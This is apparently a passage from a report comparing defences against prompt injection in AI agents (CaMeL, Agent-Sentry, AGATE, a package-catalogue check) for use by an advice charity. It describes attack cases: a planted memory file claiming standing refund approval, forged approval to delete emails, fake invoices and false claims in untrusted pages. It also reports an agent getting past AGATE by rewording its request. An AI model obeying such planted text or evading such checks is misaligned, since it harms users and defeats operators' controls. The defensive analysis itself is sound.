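*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two standard sets of tasks for AI agents. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of legitimate tasks. Louck and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the CaMeL policies they wrote for choosing software packages. A strict policy refused all 348 legitimate choices, because the name of a package could come only from the untrusted catalogue. A permissive policy allowed them all but stopped none of the 131 attacks.

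Agent-Sentry is designed to refuse fewer requests by learning what normal work looks like. It records where each detail of an action came from and compares that pattern of sources with those from earlier runs. If the pattern is ambiguous, it checks details such as recipients against a list of known values. A language model judges the remaining cases, which made up about 3% of actions in the main test.

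| System and test | Attacks blocked | Legitimate tasks allowed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on the standard tasks | 99.3% | 31.0% |
| Agent-Sentry on its own larger set of tasks | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Agent-Sentry on the standard tasks, after learning only from its own set | 90.9% | 64.4% |
| The same test, with fixed rules in place of the trained classifier | 95.0% | 79.1% |

Agent-Sentry refused between a fifth and slightly over a third of legitimate tasks when the tasks were unfamiliar. Many of those tasks resembled "pay the bill in this file", where every important detail comes from an untrusted document. The paper's headline result, 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of legitimate tasks allowed, comes from a version that Sequeira and colleagues built and tested on the same runs, so the results on unfamiliar tasks are a better guide for a new operator.

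Agent-Sentry also relies partly on the agent's own model to report where each value came from, but other code checks some of these reports. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that a fake invoice with the attacker's account number in the usual place may get through.

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that decides whether to allow an action without using a language model. It checks who authorised the action separately from where the data came from. A user's approval covers the exact details of a request and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses. In one test, a planted memory file claimed that the user had permanently approved refunds. When the operator hadn't authorised the refund tool, AGATE refused the request, because text in a file doesn't count as approval.

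AGATE tracks data by looking for file names and short stretches of text that the agent read earlier. This caused eight refusals across six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five of the refusals happened because the task legitimately reused text from a file. The researchers didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result.

The same method also missed an attack. An agent tried to permanently delete emails based on a forged approval, and AGATE blocked the request. The agent then reworded the details of its request so they no longer matched the recorded text, and the second request reached the simulated deletion tool. A label that stayed with the data through every rewrite would have caught this but also blocked more legitimate work.

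### False statements that shape an answer

Agent-Sentry does not cover attacks that change only what the assistant writes, for example by making it give a wrong summary or link to a fraudulent website. These attacks are the main danger for the advice charity. If a carer asks about earnings and the assistant repeats the £900 figure from an unsigned page, there is no payment or other tool call to block. The carer then takes on extra hours, and no software at the charity can prevent that.

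The charity could treat stating a benefit rate as an action that requires trusted sources. But once a model has been given signed and unsigned pages together, code can't easily tell which ones influenced a sentence. Requiring the department's signature on any page about benefit rates, as suggested earlier, avoids this problem because unsigned pages about rates never reach the model.

Louck and colleagues suggest checking whether each publisher is entitled to make its claims. Their software looks for sentences in a publisher's description that make claims about another publisher's package, and deletes them. It stopped 130 of 131 attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. On 13 other models, deleting such sentences reduced the attack's success rate from 50.7% to 10.3%.

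The check works well in a catalogue, where the software knows who published each entry and most honest entries describe only themselves. It would suit an advice charity less well, because other charities' pages are useful largely for explaining the department's rules, and a strict version would delete those explanations along with the false claims. The check also does not catch false claims that publishers make about themselves.
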